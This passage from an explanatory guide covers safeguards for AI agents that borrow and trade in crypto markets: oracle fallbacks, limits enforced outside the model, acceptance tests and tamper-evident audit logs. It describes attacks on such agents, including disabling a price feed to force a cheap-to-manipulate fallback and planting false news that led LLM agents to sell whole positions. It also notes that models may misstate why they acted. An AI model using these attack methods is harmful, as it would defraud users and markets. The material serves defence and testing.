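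When the agent can't establish the price of ETH, it should stop borrowing but keep repaying. Suppose its feed and the lending contract's feed both freeze at $2,500 while ETH falls to $1,900. If the agent borrows another 50,000 stablecoins, its true health factor will be 0.94, and liquidators can act as soon as the contract's feed recovers. If a falsely low price leads the agent to repay 72,000 stablecoins it already holds, it loses little more than a transaction fee, although it has less left in reserve. Repaying because of a false price can be expensive if the agent has to sell ETH to get the stablecoins.

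Lending services make a similar distinction. Aave's *Frozen Markets and Reserves* explains that freezing an asset's market blocks new deposits and loans but still allows repayments, withdrawals and liquidations. Pausing the market blocks all of these. An agent can't reduce its debt during a pause, so it needs a health factor high enough to survive one.

Liquity V2, another lending service, has a Safety Mode that restricts borrowers but lets them add collateral and repay debt, according to Liquity. Nobody can pause the service by hand. Liquity's *Risk Disclosure* says that a market shuts down automatically if its oracle fails or the collateral's price falls far enough. Dedaub, which audited the code, called it aggressive to shut down after a single price request fails or returns an outdated price, but acknowledged that a contract can hardly tell a temporary failure from a permanent one. An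 agent can request the price again a minute later before it stops.

Delaying liquidations gives borrowers time to repay, but it exposes lenders to losses. *Grace Sentinel Recommendations*, a risk analysis posted on Aave's forum, modelled a three-hour delay during five-standard-deviation price moves. In the worst case, about $200,000 of debt became open to liquidation, with only about $2,000 of new insolvencies. The analysis assumed nobody opened new positions, and losses could be much higher in a market with larger or riskier loans.

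Aave used to block borrowing and delay liquidations on a rollup after its operator had been offline. According to Aave's current documentation, version 3.7 removed this protection, though some markets may still run version 3.6. An agent that borrows on a rollup should check which version its market uses and shouldn't count on delayed liquidation.

### A fallback as strong as the source it replaces

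If an attacker can disable the main source, the agent is only as safe as its fallback. The cost of deceiving it is whichever of these is smaller:

- the cost of falsifying the main source
- the cost of disabling the main source + the cost of falsifying the fallback

In an earlier example, bribing enough reporters to falsify a feed cost $2.2 million. Suppose that when the feed goes offline, the agent falls back on the pool of 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million stablecoins, where pushing the price down to $2,250 costs an attacker about $7,000. If the attacker can knock the feed offline for $5,000, deceiving the agent costs $12,000 instead of $2.2 million. The attackers in the KelpDAO theft used the same method when they forced LayerZero's verifier onto two altered nodes.

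An agent can also switch to its fallback by mistake. Zellic's *Incorrect L2 sequencer uptime feed integration* describes a contract that checked the age of the last report from a feed showing whether a rollup's operator was online. That feed updates only when the operator goes offline or comes back, so its last report is old after a long period without outages. The contract treated the old report as a fault and used the fallback price, although the main source was working.

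A weaker fallback is still useful for decisions where a mistake costs little. The agent could use the pool's price to decide whether to repay debt from its reserve, but not whether to sell ETH.

### One decision worked through

Suppose the example agent keeps its reserve as 80 ETH, worth $200,000 at $2,500 each, instead of 100,000 stablecoins. It reads four prices:

| Source | Price | Age |
|---|---|---|
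| Website A | $1,900 | 5 seconds |
| Website B | $1,902 | 8 seconds |
| An exchange | $2,500 | 4 seconds |
| The lending contract's oracle | $2,500 | 70 minutes |

The exchange's price is far from the two websites' prices, which are the only other recent ones. The oracle's price is older than the agent's 65-minute limit, so the agent can't use it to support the exchange's price. Both websites take their prices from the same pool, so they count as one source. The agent therefore has two usable sources, and they disagree.

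At $1,900 its health factor is 1.01. It can sell the 80 ETH and repay debt now, or wait ten minutes for better evidence. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- If $1,900 is false, ETH is really worth $2,500 and someone has moved the pool in the earlier example. The agent can sell immediately only in that pool. Waiting costs nothing.
- If $1,900 is real, the lending contract's oracle catches up during the wait. Liquidators act once, at the price ETH has reached by then, and receive a 5 percent bonus.
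- The cost of trading is the same now as later.

Selling 80 ETH into the manipulated pool brings in about $142,000, a loss of $58,000. If the crash is real and ETH falls to $1,850 during the wait, the health factor drops to 0.99, and liquidators can repay half of the debt and take a bonus of $15,000. The 80 ETH also lose another $4,000 in value, so waiting costs $19,000.

If p is the probability that the low price is false, selling is better when

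p × loss from selling at a false price < (1 − p) × loss from waiting in a real crash

With these figures, the break-even chance that the crash is false is 19,000 ÷ (19,000 + 58,000), or about 25 percent. The agent should therefore sell all 80 ETH only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the crash is real.

Selling 20 ETH is less risky. It loses about $12,700 if the price is false, but still raises enough to prevent a liquidation at $1,850. The table also includes a deeper crash, in which liquidators could repay the whole debt if the agent waited.

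| Price after the wait, if the crash is real | Loss avoided by selling 80 ETH | Sell 80 if p is below | Loss avoided by selling 20 ETH | Sell 20 if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | $0 | Never | $0 | Never |
| $1,850 | $19,000 | 25% | $16,000 | 56% |
| $1,710 | $45,200 | 44% | $19,700 | 61% |

If both prices seem equally likely to be right and the agent expects a further fall, selling 20 ETH is better than waiting, but selling all 80 is worse. Nobody can measure p precisely, but the owner can calculate the thresholds in advance and decide which evidence would put the agent's estimate of p above or below each one.

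If the agent had its usual reserve of 100,000 stablecoins, it should use all of it to repay debt at once, then keep checking the price. Repaying would cost only a fee if the price was false, and would keep the agent safe from liquidation until ETH fell to $1,562.50 if the crash was real.

### Limits outside the model

The program that enforces a limit of 20 ETH must be separate from the model that proposes a sale. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design in which the model can only propose a transaction. A separate program checks the agent's identity, its limits, the current rules and any approval it needs. If these checks pass, the program issues a token that authorises that exact transaction once. If it can't verify something important, it refuses the transaction or refers it to a person.

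The test included 36 unauthorised transactions, some with excessive amounts or substituted recipients and some that repeated earlier payments. An agent with direct access to payments carried out all 36. An agent whose own software checked some of the rules carried out 20, and the separated design carried out none. All three completed the eight legitimate transactions.

The test used fixed cases and no working language model. Gong and colleagues note that a score of zero is expected when a check is mandatory. The result shows that the mechanism blocks the cases it was built for, but not how often attackers would get around it in practice.

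Such a program doesn't make the model's decisions correct, either. It would allow a sale of 20 ETH at a false price, because the sale is within the limit. The owner should therefore set each limit at an amount they can afford to lose, and add a daily limit so that the agent can't repeat the mistake every hour.

### What published designs leave out

FARSIGHT, a 2026 study by Wang and Saxena, examined whether designers build in such protections. It rated 15 academic designs for stock-trading agents, chosen from 127 candidate papers. No design both records where news came from and requires an independent source to confirm it. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, takes over four minutes per decision.

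Seven of the designs have published code, but none of that code enforces a stop-loss (a sale triggered by a set loss) or a cap on positions independently of the model. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk-control agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes, so an owner who adopts a published design should check the code as well as the paper.

These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker. A company that deployed one might add the missing controls. The ratings are also based only on what the papers describe, which is weaker evidence than a test of a running system.

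The same study included the fake-headline test described earlier, in which three models sold entire positions. Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices. In half of the cases, it also received an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time.

### A simulated market of 400 agents

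Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100 a share to find out what happens when many such agents own it. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, based on the choices the models had made in the earlier test. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

With 400 agents, the false report made the price fall by at least 5 percent in every run, whichever model the agents followed. Together the agents held 120,000 shares. When one large seller sold that many over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell by only 2.6 percent. The agents caused a larger fall because each sold everything in one order, and all their orders arrived within about four minutes.

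The study tested three controls. One made agents ignore a report until a second source confirmed it. Another capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading after a loss of 3 percent. The third, an automatic halt, froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall. The table shows the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs, with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's choices.

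| Control | False report | One large seller | Crash from another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| **No agents in the market** | **0.1%** | **2.6%** | **9.2%** |

Requiring a second source stopped the false report but did not help with the other two shocks, because in those the agents were reacting to prices. When half of the agents wrongly accepted the report as confirmed, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs. The halt and the limits together prevented a crash even in that case.

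The agents' own trades also triggered the halt unnecessarily. In an hour with no shock, they did so 0.6 times on average with DeepSeek and 2.4 times with Gemini. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so halts took up about 10 percent of the hour with DeepSeek and 40 percent with Gemini. A less sensitive setting reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts.

The researchers conclude that a loss limit should stop an agent from trading, not make it sell. When they replaced the limit with a stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents over their limits.

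That advice needs to change for an agent with a loan, because a borrower who stops trading may be liquidated, while an investor who stops still has the shares. The example agent's halt should block sales, new loans and transfers to new addresses, but still let the agent repay debt from its reserve.

### How far the simulation applies

The crash depends partly on timing. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 did so in 97 percent. The simulated stock was also thinly traded, and crashing a larger market takes more agents.

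Most of the agents' choices came from a table of earlier answers, nine for each situation. As a check on this method, Luna made the agents' decisions live after the false report, and the market crashed in 14 of 15 runs, the same number as with the table.

The simulation also has no loans, liquidations or automated market makers. On a blockchain, forced sales of collateral could make a crash worse, and a halt on the agents' own orders wouldn't stop liquidators. The study is good evidence that limits outside the model can contain a shared mistake, but its percentages don't predict what would happen in DeFi.

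### An acceptance test

Before an agent controls real money, its owner can run it on recorded and altered data with its transactions going to a test network.

| Test | What the owner does | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Replays the data from cases such as Blend, Nostra and KelpDAO | Reject the false value |
| Failed safeguards | Replays the LUNA price floor and Aave's faulty cap | Notice that the bounded price differs from the market |
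| Missing sources | Disconnects or delays each source in turn | Keep the same quorum and still be able to repay |
| Shared failure | Gives the same false price to every source that uses one vendor or pool | Treat them as one source |
| False news | Adds new, ordinary-looking reports without marking them as false | Check other evidence before selling |
| Real emergencies | Replays true crashes and true reports of hacks | Repay or leave in time |
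| A wrong model | Replaces the model with a program that requests the most harmful transactions | Stay within every limit |

The false reports have to be new, because a model may remember a famous hoax. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases.

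In the last test, the owner can copy the attacks that Gong and colleagues used, which include an expired permission, a missing approval, an old version of the rules, and wrong amounts and recipients. The replacement program should also split a large forbidden payment into many small ones to check that the daily limit works.

The owner then needs to know the rate of missed attacks, which is the share of attacks that led to a harmful transaction, and the rate of false stops, which is how often the agent refused to act on honest data. The owner can measure false stops by running the agent on live data for a month without letting it trade. False stops cost the most on volatile days, so the owner should add recordings of such days if the month has none.

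A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that the defences work. If the agent misses none of 60 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 attacks without a miss. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

The owner should repeat the test after changing the model, the rules or a source. Ren and colleagues warn that companies may update the models they host without telling users, so the model that passed may not be the one now running. Repeating part of the test every week would help detect such updates.

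### Records for an auditor

If the example agent sells 20 ETH at a false price, an auditor will want to know what it had read and why its rules allowed the sale. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs, and found that none of the studies they reviewed kept enough of them to reconstruct a single decision. For this sale, the agent's software could save the following:

| Record | Entry for the sale |
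|---|---|
| Data received | All four prices exactly as they arrived, with their sources and times |
| Checks | Oracle price too old; two websites counted as one source; no quorum |
| Memory | Any saved notes that the agent used, and where they came from |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the rules |
| Request | Sell 20 ETH and repay debt with the proceeds |
| Permission | Within the limit of 20 ETH; no person's approval needed |
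| Result | Transaction number, amount received and remaining debt |
| Model's explanation | Saved as a claim to test |

The agent should also log each decision to wait, because waiting can cost as much as a bad sale and the ledger doesn't record it.

Researchers disagree about whether to save the model's explanation. Ren and colleagues keep it but treat it as the weakest evidence, since models sometimes misstate why they acted. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave out the model's reasoning and save only the action it proposed. They argue that reasoning varies between versions of a model and may contain private information, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

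An auditor who reruns the rules on the saved data should get exactly the same result, but rerunning the model may give a different one. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. A different answer from the model therefore doesn't prove that someone altered the record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make alterations detectable by including in each record a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks its link to the next. Their system also combines each batch of records into a Merkle root, like the one in a block header, and publishes a hash derived from that root on a blockchain. An auditor can check a record against the published hash without trusting the agent's owner.

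In tests on simulated activity, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder records, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 records, in batches of 100, cost $2.30 on a rollup.

The system can't show that a record was true when the agent wrote it. Someone who takes over the agent's computer can write false records from then on, and can change any that the system hasn't yet published or copied elsewhere. The system can't detect unrecorded actions either. An auditor can find some of the missing records by checking the ledger, since every transaction from the agent's account should have a matching record.
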